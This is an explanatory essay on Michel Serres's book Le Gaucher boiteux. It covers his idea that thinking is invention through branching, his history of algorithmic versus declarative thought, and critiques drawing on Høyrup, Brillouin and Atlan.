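# Michel Serres's "Le Gaucher boiteux" on algorithmic thought and invention

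## The book and its author

*Le Gaucher boiteux* ("The Lame Left-Hander") is a 2015 book by the French philosopher Michel Serres (1930–2019). It is about what counts as thinking, what can think, and how thinking produces anything new. Serres held that to think is to invent, and that invention happens where something loses its balance and leaves its expected course. He called such a point a branching (*bifurcation*). He also admired algorithms, the procedures that a person or a machine follows in fixed steps to reach a result. Readers have to work out for themselves how well this admiration fits with his view of invention.

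Serres grew up in Agen, in south-west France, where his father and grandfather dredged the river Garonne. According to Christopher Watkin's *Michel Serres book project update* (2019), Serres entered the Naval Academy at Brest in 1949, soon resigned, and in 1952 won a place at the École Normale Supérieure, the elite Paris college, where he and Jacques Derrida were two of only four students in their year to choose philosophy. He later served two years as a naval officer, then wrote an 800-page thesis on Leibniz and his mathematical models, which appeared in 1968. At the University of Paris 1 he taught the history of science in the history department, because the philosophers did not give him a place in theirs. Roger-Pol Droit's obituary, *Le philosophe et académicien Michel Serres est mort* (2019), mentions a trace of bitterness about this, and Serres's mistaken belief that he was the great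 outcast of French philosophy. He also had a career in America, first at Johns Hopkins and then at Stanford. The Académie française elected him in 1990. He reached his widest audience late, with *Petite Poucette* (2012), a short book about the generation that grew up with smartphones. According to Watkin's *SPEP 2020 video and paper* (2021), it sold more than 300,000 copies in France.

### Publication, translations and reviews

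Le Pommier, a Paris house that Serres had helped to found, published *Le gaucher boiteux* in its essay series in 2015, at 264 pages. The French national library also lists a 2017 edition from the same publisher.

Serres's book is cited with two subtitles, *Figures de la pensée* ("Figures of Thought") and *Puissance de la pensée* ("The Power of Thought"). The second is preferable. French state librarians use it in their catalogue record, in square brackets to show that the wording came from somewhere other than the title page, and Watkin also cites it. *Figures de la pensée* appears in Connor's *Michel Serres Bibliography* and in Taralle's early review, *Le Gaucher Boiteux. Figures de la pensée* (2015). Taralle also gives the book 450 pages, so he may have copied both details from an advance notice, though this is a guess. Gaspare Polizzi's interview *Sei domande a Michel Serres* (2016) uses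 both subtitles.

The Italian translation, by Chiara Tartarini, was published by Bollati Boringhieri in 2016 as *Il mancino zoppo*. Its subtitle, *Dal metodo non nasce niente* ("Nothing is born of method"), is different again and blunter. There seems to be no English translation. Connor lists English versions of many of Serres's books but none of this one, though his list misses a few translations that do exist, and Watkin was still translating from the French himself in 2024. Every line of the book quoted here therefore comes through either Watkin, who gives page numbers in the French edition, or Polizzi, who asked Serres in two interviews what he meant by passages in the Italian edition.

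The first reviewers saw the book as a summing-up of Serres's work. Taralle, writing for a journal of school administrators in June 2015, called it his sixtieth book and the quintessence of all the others, found it hard to summarise, and recommended reading it as one would follow a fitness trail. Polizzi called it a true intellectual autobiography and reported that Serres drew a large, attentive audience when he presented it at the Turin book fair. Both reviewers were charmed by the book, and neither looked for weaknesses in its argument.

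The book is partly autobiographical, and by Watkin's count Serres asks "who am I?" in it eleven times. Watkin, an admirer, finds the stories Serres told about his childhood "just a little too neat", as if every detail had foreshadowed his philosophy. The same suspicion applies when Serres offers his own life as evidence for how thought works.

According to Taralle, the book runs from the Big Bang to an "Éloge de l'actuel" (In Praise of the Actual), and Serres goes back over his own books along the way. Watkin's page references give more detail. By page 15 Serres is treating animal and plant species as products of thought. He discusses characters as a way of doing philosophy around page 53, and on page 72 he complains that governments split themselves into ministries when any serious question now touches all of them. He retells Plato's cave on page 204, and on page 226 he offers the slogan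 "Fédérer, penser, même combat!" (roughly, joining things up and thinking are the same fight).

### The Great Story

What lets a book about thinking begin with the Big Bang is the Great Story (*Grand Récit*), Serres's single history of the universe, life and humanity, told as a series of branchings. He explained the idea to Polizzi in 2016. Historians who recount only what people did among themselves have forgotten the world those people lived in. But the world has a history too, and scientists can now date it: the Big Bang, the formation of the Earth, the first living thing, the appearance of each species. Without inert things and living things we would not exist, Serres said, and they are therefore part of our history. (The "therefore" goes by rather quickly. Oxygen is a condition of every parliament, and few historians of parliaments mention it.)

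Bensaude-Vincent, Korthals Altes and Webb (2024), in *Michel Serres*, date Serres's Great Story to the 2000s, late in his work, and contrast it with his earlier view that there are many different times. Watkin, quoted by Phillips (2021) in *The Accident in Being*, notes that Serres had already written about how signs and messages pass between living things. In his account, telling a story of the universe let Serres go further and give the non-human world something like the identity a person gets from a life story.

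It also requires him to define thinking in a way that does not depend on having a brain. In a passage that Polizzi quotes, Serres names four operations as the minimum: receiving, transmitting, storing and processing information. Everything that exists does these things, he says, so everything thinks, at least in this thin sense. He means information in the physicist's sense, a measure of how improbable an event or message is, regardless of its meaning. He takes this idea from Léon Brillouin, who tied information to rarity and treated it as the opposite of entropy.

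Even if one accepts all this, Serres may seem to have settled the matter by definition. A river and a physicist can both process information without doing the same thing in any interesting sense. Serres partly conceded this when Polizzi asked him how one gets from information to the power of thought. He answered that information in the scientific sense has no meaning, and that meaning is what matters to us. Two people who decide to learn quantum physics can find all the information on Wikipedia and understand none of it until somebody, usually a teacher, turns it into knowledge. For Serres, knowledge is information that someone has understood, so the river presumably has none.

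In a passage on the last page, which Polizzi read back to him, Serres writes that the book began in the Big Bang and closes by trying to "invent tomorrow". He says that it certainly branched and limped along the way, and so he must start again. He has celebrated knowledge "from information to invention", and he promises a philosophy of history to complete the work.

Serres kept the promise the following year with *Darwin, Bonaparte et le Samaritain* (2016), which divides the past into an age of origins, a hard age and a soft age. He borrowed the scheme from Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk, and told Polizzi (2018), in *Michel Serres. Perché ho scritto alcuni dei miei libri*, that no philosopher of history since had escaped it. The hard age belongs to conquerors such as Napoleon, whom Serres judges by the number of dead they left. Peace, medicine and digital networks mark the soft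 age, in which he thought we now live. *Un nouveau grand récit*, a review in Le Quotidien du Médecin, is sceptical and presents Serres as starry-eyed about the internet, joking that happiness has become as simple as a click. The criticism also applies to the 2015 book, because the future Serres wants to invent there rests on much the same hopes.

### Characters and figures of thought

Serres makes many of his arguments through characters. Hermes, the Greek messenger god, gave his name to a series of five volumes published between 1969 and 1980 and stands for an age in which communication has replaced production as society's main activity. Pantope is a traveller who goes everywhere. Petite Poucette ("Thumbelina") is a girl who types with her thumbs. The lame left-hander, who joined them in 2015, represents someone who moves forward because he is off balance.

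Serres told Polizzi in 2018 that he did not simply state his ideas because a philosopher is a generalist who has to speak about everything, in every available form, from algebra and biochemistry to poems and stories. He saw nothing eccentric in this. Watkin notes, in an essay for the journal issue that Bensaude-Vincent and colleagues edited, that Serres counted Plato's Socrates, Descartes's evil genius, Voltaire's Candide, Nietzsche's Zarathustra and Camus's Sisyphus among his predecessors.

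The nearest comparison is with Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who wrote in *What Is Philosophy?* (1991) that philosophers create concepts with the help of "conceptual personae". These are figures, such as the friend, the stranger or the revolutionary people, through whom a philosopher thinks. Serres admired the idea but reversed it, so that the persona no longer serves the concept. As Watkin puts it, Serres sees the concept as what remains when someone distils and reduces a character. A beautiful person, for example, is beautiful in a way that the abstract idea of beauty is not. Watkin adds that Deleuze and Guattari's personae are generic types while Serres's characters have names. This is less convincing, since Socrates and Zarathustra are also among Deleuze and Guattari's examples.

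Serres did not settle on what to call his own creations. In 2011 he readily used the term "conceptual character", and said that such a character mattered even more than the concept because it has an almost independent life. In 2018 he told Polizzi that he would not call them conceptual at all, and that they were real characters one might meet in the street, such as the lame left-hander. He also denied that they were masks for himself, and in a 2014 book of interviews he admitted a resemblance only to Pantope. That denial is hard to maintain for the left-hander, because Serres was left-handed and writes in "Le Gaucher boiteux" that he limps slightly.

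Characters are one kind of what Serres calls figures of thought, recurring forms in which he sees thought at work. Watkin lists Ulysses, Don Quixote, Harlequin and Dostoevsky's Grand Inquisitor, but also the daisy, the *pas de deux* and the Fosbury flop, a backward high jump. Serres says that all figures emerge from the movement of the universe, of life, of the body and of cultures, "in short of thought" (p. 178).

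The term "figure" covers a flower, a novel's hero and a jumping technique, so it risks covering everything. Two conditions narrow it somewhat. First, a figure must once have been new. A species counts because it was a branching in the Great Story, a form of life that had not existed before. Second, a figure joins the general to the individual. Don Quixote is one particular man and also a way of being in the world that other people can fall into.

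The cave on page 204 shows how Serres argues with such material. In Plato's story, a prisoner climbs out of a cave into daylight and finds the one sun that makes everything visible. Serres sets beside it a scene from Jules Verne's novel *The Vanished Diamond*, in which two travellers go down into a cave with lanterns and the jewelled walls reflect the light from thousands of points. Verne's cave has many small lights instead of a single source of truth to climb towards, and Serres writes that their flickering opens "a thousand and one ways". Watkin calls this opposition by multiplication, because Serres keeps Plato's sun and adds others.

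The image of Verne's cave is lovely, but it need not trouble a Platonist, because it doesn't show that truth has many sources. Serres might have accepted this. He told the sociologist Bruno Latour that his goal was "not above all to be right" and that he wanted to give the reader what he called a global intuition, a whole way of seeing that makes sense of particular claims. To test the book, a reader first has to separate its claims from its images.

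Watkin reports that Serres also describes figures as algorithmic operators, functions that can take in endlessly many inputs and produce endlessly many results. The Fosbury flop fits this description well enough. Somebody invented it, and any trained jumper can now repeat its sequence of movements, whatever the height of the bar.

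## Calculating step by step and proving from axioms

The Fosbury flop is a loose example of a procedure, and arithmetic has stricter ones. One of them, which is not an example from Serres, approximates the square root of 2, the length of the diagonal of a square whose sides are 1. It starts with a guess, such as 3/2, and divides 2 by it to get 4/3. Since 3/2 is slightly too big, 4/3 must be slightly too small, and the root lies between them. Their average, 17/12, becomes the next guess. Repeating the steps with 17/12 gives 577/408, or about 1.414216, while the root is about 1.414214. Two rounds reduce the error from nearly nine hundredths to about two millionths.

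The Greeks proved that no fraction equals this root. Suppose a fraction p/q in lowest terms did, so that p and q are not both even. Then p² = 2q², so p² is even, and therefore p is too. Writing p as 2r gives 4r² = 2q², so q² = 2r², and q must also be even. This contradicts the assumption that p and q are not both even, so there is no such fraction.

A carpenter who knows only the proof can't cut the diagonal, because the proof doesn't give a length to mark on the wood. The procedure gives the length to any accuracy, and the same steps work for the square root of 3 or 7, but they can't establish that no fraction is exactly right. Their failure to reach an exact answer isn't evidence of this, because the same steps applied to 4, starting from 3, give 13/6 and then 313/156, and never reach 2, the exact square root.

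The averaging uses algorithmic, or procedural, thought, which reaches a result by carrying out a series of steps on particular inputs. The Greek proof uses declarative thought, which deduces particular truths from axioms or general laws. Serres thought that philosophers had admired declarative thought for two thousand years and largely forgotten algorithmic thought, and he told a history of mathematics to correct this.

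### Two origins and a revival

In *Les Origines de la géométrie* (1993), Serres argued that geometry began twice. The familiar beginning is Greek and runs from Thales through Pythagoras and Euclid to Archimedes. The older one was in Egypt and Babylon, where people calculated results instead of deducing them. Watkin, in *Michel Serres book excerpt*, considers this the book's main historical claim.

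Serres (1988), in *L'axe du cadran solaire* ("The Axis of the Sundial"), had already argued that the algorithmic thought of the Egyptians and Babylonians continued in Greece alongside the new geometry, which hid it from view. His main example is the gnomon, the upright rod of a sundial, which casts its shadow without anyone's help. Astronomers could read the solstices, the equinoxes and their latitude from the shadow, and they also kept long tables relating the angles of triangles to their sides. Serres concluded that algorithmic thought always has two parts, something mechanical that produces results and a memory that stores them, and he even called the gnomon an artificial intelligence.

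One of Serres's examples is Eratosthenes, who worked out the size of the Earth in the third century BCE. At noon on midsummer's day, a rod at Syene, in southern Egypt, cast no shadow. A rod at Alexandria did, and the sun there was a fiftieth of a circle from the vertical. Multiplying the distance between the two cities by fifty gives the distance round the Earth. The calculation only works because of a theorem about the angles a line makes with two parallels, which Serres mentions in passing, so half of the example is Greek geometry.

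In *Éloge de la philosophie en langue française* (1995), Serres says that geometers from the Greeks to Descartes scorned calculation as barely good enough for merchants, until Pascal and Leibniz took it up again in the seventeenth century. Both built calculating machines. Pascal worked on the triangle of numbers that now bears his name, in which each entry is the sum of the two above it, and Leibniz devised a binary notation and an art of combining ideas. *Les Origines de la géométrie* describes this revival with delight, saying that Leibniz "discovers America", a new world that nobody owns and where everything is still to be found.

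Serres is arguing here against Descartes, who advised a traveller lost in a forest to pick one direction and stick to it. In his thesis on Leibniz, Serres had already contrasted Descartes, who relied on geometry as the single model of mathematics, with Leibniz, who used many models, "to each labyrinth its own Ariadne's thread". Watkin adds another contrast, which runs through several of Serres's later books. Declarative and procedural thinkers both compare knowledge to light, but the declarative thinker values light for its clarity and the procedural thinker for its speed.

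The story ends with the computer. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works along a strip of paper divided into cells, each blank or holding one symbol. It reads one cell at a time and follows a finite list of rules. Given the symbol in the cell and the machine's current state, a rule determines what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next. To add one to a number written as a row of strokes, for instance, the machine moves along the row to the first blank, writes a stroke there and stops. Turing argued that machines of this kind could do any calculation a person can do by following rules. He also showed that a single machine could imitate any other if given that machine's rules on its strip, which is roughly how a computer runs programs.

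Serres described the outcome differently in different works. In *Éloge* the algorithm is "fully triumphant". In *L'Hermaphrodite* (1987) algorithmic thinking has moved into the place of the abstract mathematics that came from the Greeks and "even threatens" it. The sundial essay claims only that the two now have a parallel status, which is the most defensible version. Turing described his machine to prove that no procedure can decide, for every statement in formal logic, whether it is provable. He did so by reasoning about all possible machines at once, which is a very pure kind of declarative thought. Serres never wanted to get rid of axioms. He told the philosopher Peter Hallward in 2003 that he was "a child of Bourbaki and Turing", and Bourbaki was a group of French mathematicians who rebuilt their subject from axioms.

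This history doesn't depend on *Le Gaucher boiteux*. Watkin, who gives a page reference for almost everything he attributes to Serres, draws his account of algorithms from Serres's other books and doesn't cite this one. In a passage of the 2015 book that Polizzi quotes, Serres counts four operations as the minimum of thinking. They are a fair description of what a computer does with information, and they don't include deduction. The book thus widens the scope of his account by making something like procedure the basis of all thinking, including whatever a crystal or a bacterium does. Serres had partly said this in 1988, when he called intelligence coextensive with the universe. The book's real novelty is its move from information to invention, which the history of algorithms doesn't explain.

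### What Serres admired in procedures

Watkin finds three virtues in procedural thought as Serres describes it, one of which is that it advances case by case. In *Éloge*, Serres gives the example of law. Algorithmic reason could in principle build up a universal jurisprudence without laws by moving from each case to its neighbours, whereas a law "invades the universe" all at once. On this view, Descartes insists on complete certainty and may end up with nothing, while Leibniz accepts degrees of truth. A procedure can supply useful tools even to people who don't fully understand what they are dealing with. The fraction 17/12 is one such tool, since it is inexact but accurate enough for most carpentry. The legal example is weaker, because although courts that decide by precedent do proceed from case to case, a precedent guides the next judge only because somebody has drawn a rule from it.

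Procedures also prescribe operations without fixing their content. Alphabetical order determines where any word goes in a dictionary, but it isn't a claim about anything. The averaging rule likewise works whether it starts from 2 or from 7. Watkin treats this as a contrast with declarative thought, though it's hard to see why, since a theorem about all triangles doesn't fix which triangle you apply it to either.

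Serres valued procedures most for keeping individual cases in view. He told the interviewers of *Pantopie* (2014) that anyone who wanted to know about circles once had to start from the concept, a suitcase big enough for every round thing in the world. Now, he said, a search engine will show you as many of the round things themselves as you like. In a medical example from *Petite Poucette*, a student no longer studies "the hip" in general but looks at a scan of the left hip of an eighty-year-old man, then at another person's, and so builds up knowledge that reaches beyond any of them. Serres had already written in *Éloge*, three years before the founding of Google, that singular things travel "towards the universal along algorithmic paths".

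The hip is the better of the two examples. No patient has the textbook hip, and a surgeon who has seen two hundred real ones will notice things that a definition leaves out. But the student needs some anatomy to know which part of the scan is the hip. The search engine, too, must have some general means of separating round things from square ones, whether it relies on captions that people wrote or on patterns in earlier pictures. The concept is still at work, only out of sight of the person searching. Nor will any number of pictures establish that the ratio of circumference to diameter is the same in every circle. Serres went much too far when he said in *Pantopie* that in his philosophy "there are no concepts; there are examples and events". (It is a very general thing to say.)

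### The Babylonian evidence

Serres has some support for the idea that mathematics began with procedures, though the question is one for specialists who read clay tablets. The computer scientist Donald Knuth said in 1972 that the Babylonians had "genuine algorithms". He noticed that their worked problems multiply by a factor even when it is 1, which would be pointless in a one-off calculation but makes sense in a general method. Others have since applied the word "algorithm" to the mathematics of most ancient civilisations.

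The historian Høyrup (2018), in *When is the algorithm concept pertinent*, thinks that the concept suits some mathematical traditions and not others. It fits ancient China, where the *Nine Chapters* typically states an abstract rule and then gives problems that the rule solves, and Sanskrit mathematics, where authors put their rules into verse and commentators supplied the examples. It does not fit Old Babylonian mathematics, whose problem texts date mostly from 1800 to 1600 BCE. Teachers there worked through problems with particular numbers, and students learned to vary the method as the next problem required.

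Høyrup argues that a worked example is not an algorithm, even if it seems to contain its rule, because it shows only one path through the flow chart. The Babylonian solutions run straight from start to finish, without the branching points where a true algorithm's next step depends on the numbers. The historian Jim Ritter set out one solution as a procedure with a smaller procedure inside it, but Høyrup observes that the Babylonian doing the calculation left out a doubling and a halving because they would cancel each other. Someone following instructions blindly would have done both. At least one tablet states an abstract rule, but so obscurely that modern scholars have disputed its meaning since the 1930s. Høyrup suspects that Babylonian students struggled with it too and that their teachers gave up on such rules as a result. Abstract procedures with branches appear in Babylonian texts only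 much later, in the astronomy of the first millennium BCE.

More awkwardly for Serres, Høyrup holds that many of these problems, which scholars once read as operations on pure numbers, describe cutting up squares and rectangles and pasting the pieces together. If so, the people Serres places at the non-Greek origin of algorithmic thought were already reasoning about shapes, and they often understood why their methods worked. The merchants don't quite fit Serres's account either. In late medieval Italy, their sons learned one abstract rule, for problems of proportion, and nearly everything else from worked examples. Høyrup finds unmistakable algorithms in a thirteenth-century Latin textbook, Sacrobosco's *Algorismus vulgaris*, which teaches students to add by checking whether the sum of two digits is less than ten, exactly ten, or more.

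Greek mathematics also mixes algorithm and proof. Høyrup points out that the first proposition in Euclid's *Elements*, the construction of an equilateral triangle, is a perfect algorithm with a proof attached. Serres explains another of Euclid's procedures, which finds the largest number that divides two others. For 20 and 12, dividing 20 by 12 leaves 8, dividing 12 by 8 leaves 4, and 4 goes exactly into 8, so the answer is 4. Euclid also uses the procedure to test whether two lengths have a common measure. They have none if the remainders never run out. For the diagonal and side of a square, each remainder is about 0.414 times the one before, so the remainders never run out, which is another way to show that the square root of 2 is not a fraction. Nobody can finish the steps, so one has to see that the pattern repeats and prove that it must.

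Serres explains in the sundial essay why he found algorithms in Babylon. Historians used to regard an instrument with a set of tables as an early stage of science that still lacked a Newton. But "we have just contracted a new habit", he writes, of seeing machines and their memories side by side, so the old astronomy can now pass for a complete form of knowledge. Høyrup describes the same habit as a hazard. Earlier scholars found algebra in Babylon because algebra was the mathematics they knew, and he thinks that "algorithm" has caught on partly because it sounds modern and attracts funding.

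Serres could have replied that all mathematics treats its past like this. Bensaude-Vincent's *Michel Serres, historiador de las ciencias* (2019) explains that, in *Les Origines de la géométrie*, Serres has every inventor rebuild the subject and pick out new ancestors for it. She reports that the book shocked historians of mathematics and that Serres never established a real dialogue with historians. His theory explains fairly well why a philosopher in the age of computers discovered a Babylonian origin, but it gives no reason to believe that the Babylonians thought as he described. Høyrup's Babylonians, who taught through successive examples and did without the general rule, suit Serres's deeper preferences better than his own Babylonians do.

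### Fragments and wholes

Serres says that there are only examples, yet he also tells one story of the entire universe. Hallward raised this apparent conflict with him in 2003, saying that some of his work insists on the labour of finding a way round each obstacle, while some appeals to wholes that look like absolute principles. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles objected more sharply that Serres tries to extract a general theory from sciences which imply that there are no general theories. Bruno Latour had similar doubts about how Serres's love of synthesis fitted with his disruptive characters, such as Hermes and the parasite.

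Readers of Serres have found both tendencies in him. Webb (2019), in *Pensar lo múltiple sin el concepto*, starts from *Genèse* (1982), where Serres aims to speak of the multiple without relying on concepts or unity. Jalon (1991), in *M. Serres y el dialogo entre las ciencias*, instead saw a single mathematical model repeated over and over, and thought Serres therefore had difficulty with the less formal sciences.

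Stephanie Posthumus, an ecocritic, defended Serres by arguing that Hayles and Latour share a postmodern assumption that nothing can lead from the local to the global. Watkin agrees, and adds that the critics picture the universal as Descartes did, as a law imposed on particular cases that erases their differences. Serres's universal is supposed to grow out of the cases as the links between them multiply. He illustrates this in the preface to *Le Tiers-Instruit*, where Harlequin returns from the moon and disappoints his audience by reporting that everything there is just as it is here. They point to his patchwork coat, which seems to contradict him. He takes off one coat after another, down to a tattooed skin of as many colours. Then somebody looks again and sees Pierrot, who is entirely white, because all the colours together make white.

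Coloured lights can combine to make white, but the dyes in Harlequin's coat would make a muddy colour, so the image leaves open whether a given collection of particulars will add up to anything. Posthumus's reply also does more to explain why Hayles asks how Serres arrives at his general theory than to answer her. Her question would still stand if she had no postmodern assumptions.

Watkin's version is more substantial, and the square root of 2 is a good test of it. The fractions 3/2, 17/12 and 577/408 approach that number, much as Watkin says Serres's universal emerges little by little from its instances. But we know this from an argument that covers every step in advance, which shows that each new error equals the square of the previous error divided by twice the previous fraction. Serres has no comparable argument for the Great Story. Scientists dated its episodes one at a time, as his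 method would require, but Serres himself decided that they formed a single story.

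## Why Serres thought that invention does not follow from method

The lame left-hander can't walk straight, and Serres saw this as an advantage. He told Polizzi in 2018 that the figure revives a very old tradition in which lame, one-eyed or left-handed people stand at the beginning of things. His Greek examples are three generations of the Theban royal family: Labdacus ("lame"), his son Laius ("left" or "deformed") and Laius's son Oedipus ("swollen foot"). In the Hebrew Bible, Jacob wrestles with an angel all night and comes away with a limp and a new name, Israel. The Romans had Horatius Cocles ("one-eyed"), who held a bridge against an Etruscan army, and Mucius Scaevola ("left-handed"), who burned his right hand to show the Etruscan king that he was not afraid.

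The list is poor evidence. Jacob and Mucius were injured during the deeds that made them famous, so the injuries can't explain the deeds. Neither of the Romans founded Rome, and Cadmus, who founded Thebes, had nothing wrong with his feet as far as we know. Hephaestus, the lame god of smiths, would have been a better choice because he makes things that nobody has made before. But Serres mainly took from these stories the idea that some imbalance in the body helps it move forward.

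He included himself, writing on page 93 of the Italian edition, "I think, therefore I branch", and adding that he was already left-handed, came close to paralysis down one side, and now limps gently. He had already written in *Le Tiers-Instruit* that his double career, as sailor and scholar, came from having been a *gaucher contrarié*, a left-hander whom adults had made to use his right hand. The writer Bertrand Poirot-Delpech mentioned this in the speech with which the Académie française (1991) received Serres, and observed that he took pride in it and built theory on it.

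The sentence on page 93 rewrites Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". Descartes infers that anyone who doubts that he exists is thinking, and so must exist. Serres's version doesn't follow in the same way, because a person adding up a restaurant bill is thinking but doesn't branch. It holds only if adding up a bill isn't really thinking, which was Serres's view. In the line that Taralle quotes, he says that to think is to invent, "not to imitate or copy". *Michel Serres: To think is to invent* (CCCB, 2016), published by Barcelona's cultural centre, reports that he said, when presenting the Spanish edition in the city, that everything else is preparation, which soon slides into repetition, plagiarism and servitude.

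### Leaving balance

Serres summed up his argument to Polizzi by saying that to walk, one has to depart from equilibrium, and to think, one must always question what one has learned. The claim about walking is sound mechanics. A person who stands with her weight over both feet is stable but does not move forward. To take a step, she lets her weight move ahead of the supporting foot, begins to fall, and catches herself with the other foot.

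The second half of the argument relies on comparing the questioning of what one has learned to the small fall in each step of walking, but it leaves out how the walker catches herself. Someone who questions everything she has learned all at once has nothing left to question it with. Walking is also about the most repetitive thing a body does. The same small fall recurs at every step, and it takes a postman round the same streets each morning. Descartes's own method also begins with questioning what one has learned, which is awkward for Serres's claim that invention does not follow from method.

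Serres was answering a question about Ilya Prigogine, the Belgian chemist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on systems far from equilibrium. In a 1980 review in *Le Monde*, Serres had called one of Prigogine's books so balanced that it seemed a miracle. He now explained that this was almost a joke, because the book was all about the lack of balance.

The equation dx/dt = rx − x³ shows what a branching is in this kind of science. Here x is the state of some system and r is an adjustable setting, such as the heat under a pan. If r is negative, x returns to 0 after any disturbance. If r is 4, x can still rest at 0, but the slightest push sends it to 2 or −2, depending on the direction of the push. A thin layer of liquid behaves roughly this way. It lies still under gentle heat, but above a certain threshold it starts to roll in one direction or the other.

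So leaving balance can produce a new pattern, and a tiny accident can determine which one. Serres needed more than this, because the equation gives both possible outcomes in advance, whereas most inventions were not among the possibilities anyone had foreseen.

Serres had an older model in the Roman poet Lucretius, the subject of his *La Naissance de la physique* (1977). In Lucretius's poem, atoms fall through the void in parallel lines, and nothing happens until one swerves by the smallest possible amount. It hits a neighbour, and the collisions that follow make the world.

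### The straight line through the forest

Serres also uses small swerves to object to Descartes's traveller, who resolves to get out of the forest by walking in one direction. The objection comes from *Habiter* (2011), and Watkin sets it out in the journal issue that Bensaude-Vincent and colleagues edited. To keep a straight line, Serres says, the traveller must run from one tree to a second, and from there to a third. The second stretch may be at a tiny angle to the first, and the third to the second, until he is walking in circles and more lost than before.

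Suppose that the trees he aims for are 20 metres apart and that he turns 2 degrees too far to the right at each. After 180 trees he has walked 3.6 kilometres in a full circle and is back where he began, having never been more than about 1.15 kilometres away. If he errs to the left as often as to the right, most of the errors cancel, and after 180 trees his direction is typically off by about 27 degrees. He could do better by lining up each new tree with the two behind him. People who are lost under a cloudy sky tend to walk in circles, and they keep much straighter when they can see the sun.

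Serres is right, then, that resolving to walk straight isn't enough to make anyone do it. But Descartes offered the maxim in the part of the *Discourse on Method* that deals with morals, as a rule for acting when one doesn't know what is best. He meant it to get a lost traveller out of the wood and didn't expect it to lead to discoveries on the way.

Serres adds that nobody sails the way Descartes's traveller walks, and in *Les Cinq sens* (1985) he says the same of flying to the moon. Both take thousands of corrections for currents, weather and earlier mistakes. This is a good objection to fixing a course and never adjusting it, but a weak one to method in general. A helmsman reads the compass, compares it with the course, turns the wheel and reads the compass again. He is carrying out steps on particular inputs, so Serres's alternative is itself a procedure, and a better one than keeping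 to a fixed course.

Descartes's traveller in the forest raises a further difficulty for Serres. In Lucretius a tiny swerve starts everything, but in *Habiter* a man who deviates slightly at every tree only gets lost. Departing from the line is therefore not enough for invention. Something has to make use of the deviation, and neither the limp nor the swerve explains what that is.

### Format and event

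The 2004 book *Rameaux* ("Branches") comes closer to an explanation. In it, Serres contrasts the format, the established rules and patterns that a person learns first, with the event that departs from them. According to *Savoir, éducation, invention* (2005), the notice for his public lecture on these themes, Serres began by praising the format, then added that to invent one must leave it and risk "becoming a son". In this scheme the format is the father and the event is the son, and the notice raises the question of whether our duty to the future is to change the father under the son's influence.

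The Fosbury flop, one of the figures of thought in the 2015 book, shows how this might work. Dick Fosbury was bad at the straddle, the face-down technique that high jumpers then favored, so he went back to the old-fashioned scissors. As the bar rose, he leaned further back to get his hips over it, until he was crossing it head first on his back. He won the Olympic title that way in 1968, and within about a decade most of the best jumpers were copying him. His event has become a format that coaches now teach to beginners.

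Fosbury's case fits Serres's view very well. He had learned the format, couldn't manage it, and found something better because of his difficulty. No coach could have given him a set of steps that ended in the flop. But he did reach it through small adjustments, each of which he tested against the bar.

In *Rameaux*, method prepares for invention but doesn't guarantee it. This view is fairly common, and much milder than the claim in the later book's Italian subtitle that nothing is born of method. The philosopher Karl Popper wrote in 1934 that there is no logical method for having new ideas. He thought that philosophers should study how scientists test ideas and leave the question of how they get them to psychology. Watkin attributes a similar division to Serres. Being right means measuring something against an existing standard, which is very useful but creates nothing new. Intuition comes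 earlier and supplies the hypothesis that someone then tests, as when Galileo saw the universe as a book written in the language of mathematics.

The irrationality of the square root of 2 is a counterexample. Nobody could have discovered by measurement that the diagonal of a square has no common measure with its side, because every measurement gives a fraction. A chain of deductions established it, and the proof was itself the discovery. Serres could reply that somebody first had to think of trying such a proof, and that no rule led them to it. He would probably be right, but he would still have to admit that correct deduction can also create something new.

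### Information and rarity

In *Le Gaucher boiteux* Serres wants to explain invention well beyond humans, and he starts from the idea that everything that exists receives, stores, processes and emits information. A tree, for instance, receives less water in a dry summer. It turns the shortage into slower growth and stores the result as a narrow ring, which anyone who cuts the trunk can read. According to Watkin's essay in the journal issue, Serres copies this list from thermodynamics, where things do the same with energy. Serres had already connected information with thermodynamics in a 1977 essay, which appears in Spanish in *A propósito de Michel Serres* (2014) and describes information, whether emitted, transmitted or received, as the opposite of entropy.

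By this standard a photocopier thinks, because it receives, stores, processes and transmits information. Yet it only copies, and Serres says that copying is the opposite of thinking. He can reply that he calls the four operations a minimum, so performing them is not enough. He then needs to say what else an inventor has, and the most promising answer in the book is rarity.

In the physical sense, an event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information. An event with probability 1/8 carries 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1024 carries 10. Each bit corresponds to one well-chosen yes-or-no question, so three questions will find a coin in one of eight boxes and ten will find it in one of 1,024. Because the measure is logarithmic, the information from independent events adds up. If the two events above are independent, their joint probability is 1/8192, which gives 13 bits. In the same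 journal issue, the philosopher Massimiliano Simons gives the example of guessing Serres's first name. The clue that it begins with one of the 26 letters rules nothing out and gives 0 bits, while the clue that it begins with M gives more than 0.

Léon Brillouin connected this measure with physics. If ten gas molecules are moving about in a box, the chance that all ten are in the left half at a given moment is 1/1024, so an observer who finds them there gains 10 bits. An even split is much more likely, because 252 of the 1,024 possible arrangements produce one, so finding it gives only about 2 bits. Gases spread out because far more arrangements are spread out than bunched together, and physicists describe this spreading as an increase in entropy. Brillouin could therefore treat information as negative entropy. He added that every observer needs at least a light to see by, and that the observation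 produces more entropy than the information offsets.

Simons explains that Serres extended this to the whole world, where any organised thing is an improbable state of matter and so contains information. In the 2015 book, Serres cites Brillouin as making information "proportional to rarity". Strictly, information grows more slowly than rarity: an event with probability 1/1024 is 128 times rarer than one with probability 1/8, but carries only a little more than three times the information. Rarity seems to connect information with invention, since new species and new theorems are both rare. It also explains why copying doesn't count as invention, since a message that the receiver fully expects has a probability of 1 and carries no information.

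But any particular piece of nonsense is rare too. Suppose that someone draws 40 characters at random from the 26 letters and the space. One possible result is the theorem "the square root of two is not a fraction". Another is the falsehood "the square root of two is now a fraction", and most of the others are gibberish. Each string has the same probability, 1 in 27⁴⁰, and carries about 190 bits. If the characters instead come from someone writing English, a gibberish string is much less likely than either sentence, so it carries more information than the theorem.

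The biologist Henri Atlan belonged with Serres to an interdisciplinary circle called the Group of Ten. According to Simons, Atlan pointed out that the formula for information works only if one ignores what a message means, and that a noisy channel can't create information and at best preserves what someone puts into it. This is a serious problem for Serres, because describing the universe as things that pass information to one another doesn't yet explain where anything new comes from. Atlan's solution was that an error in one part can add variety to the whole. When a cell miscopies a gene, the copy is less faithful, but the population gains a variant. Most such variants are useless or harmful, and natural selection has to keep the few that work.

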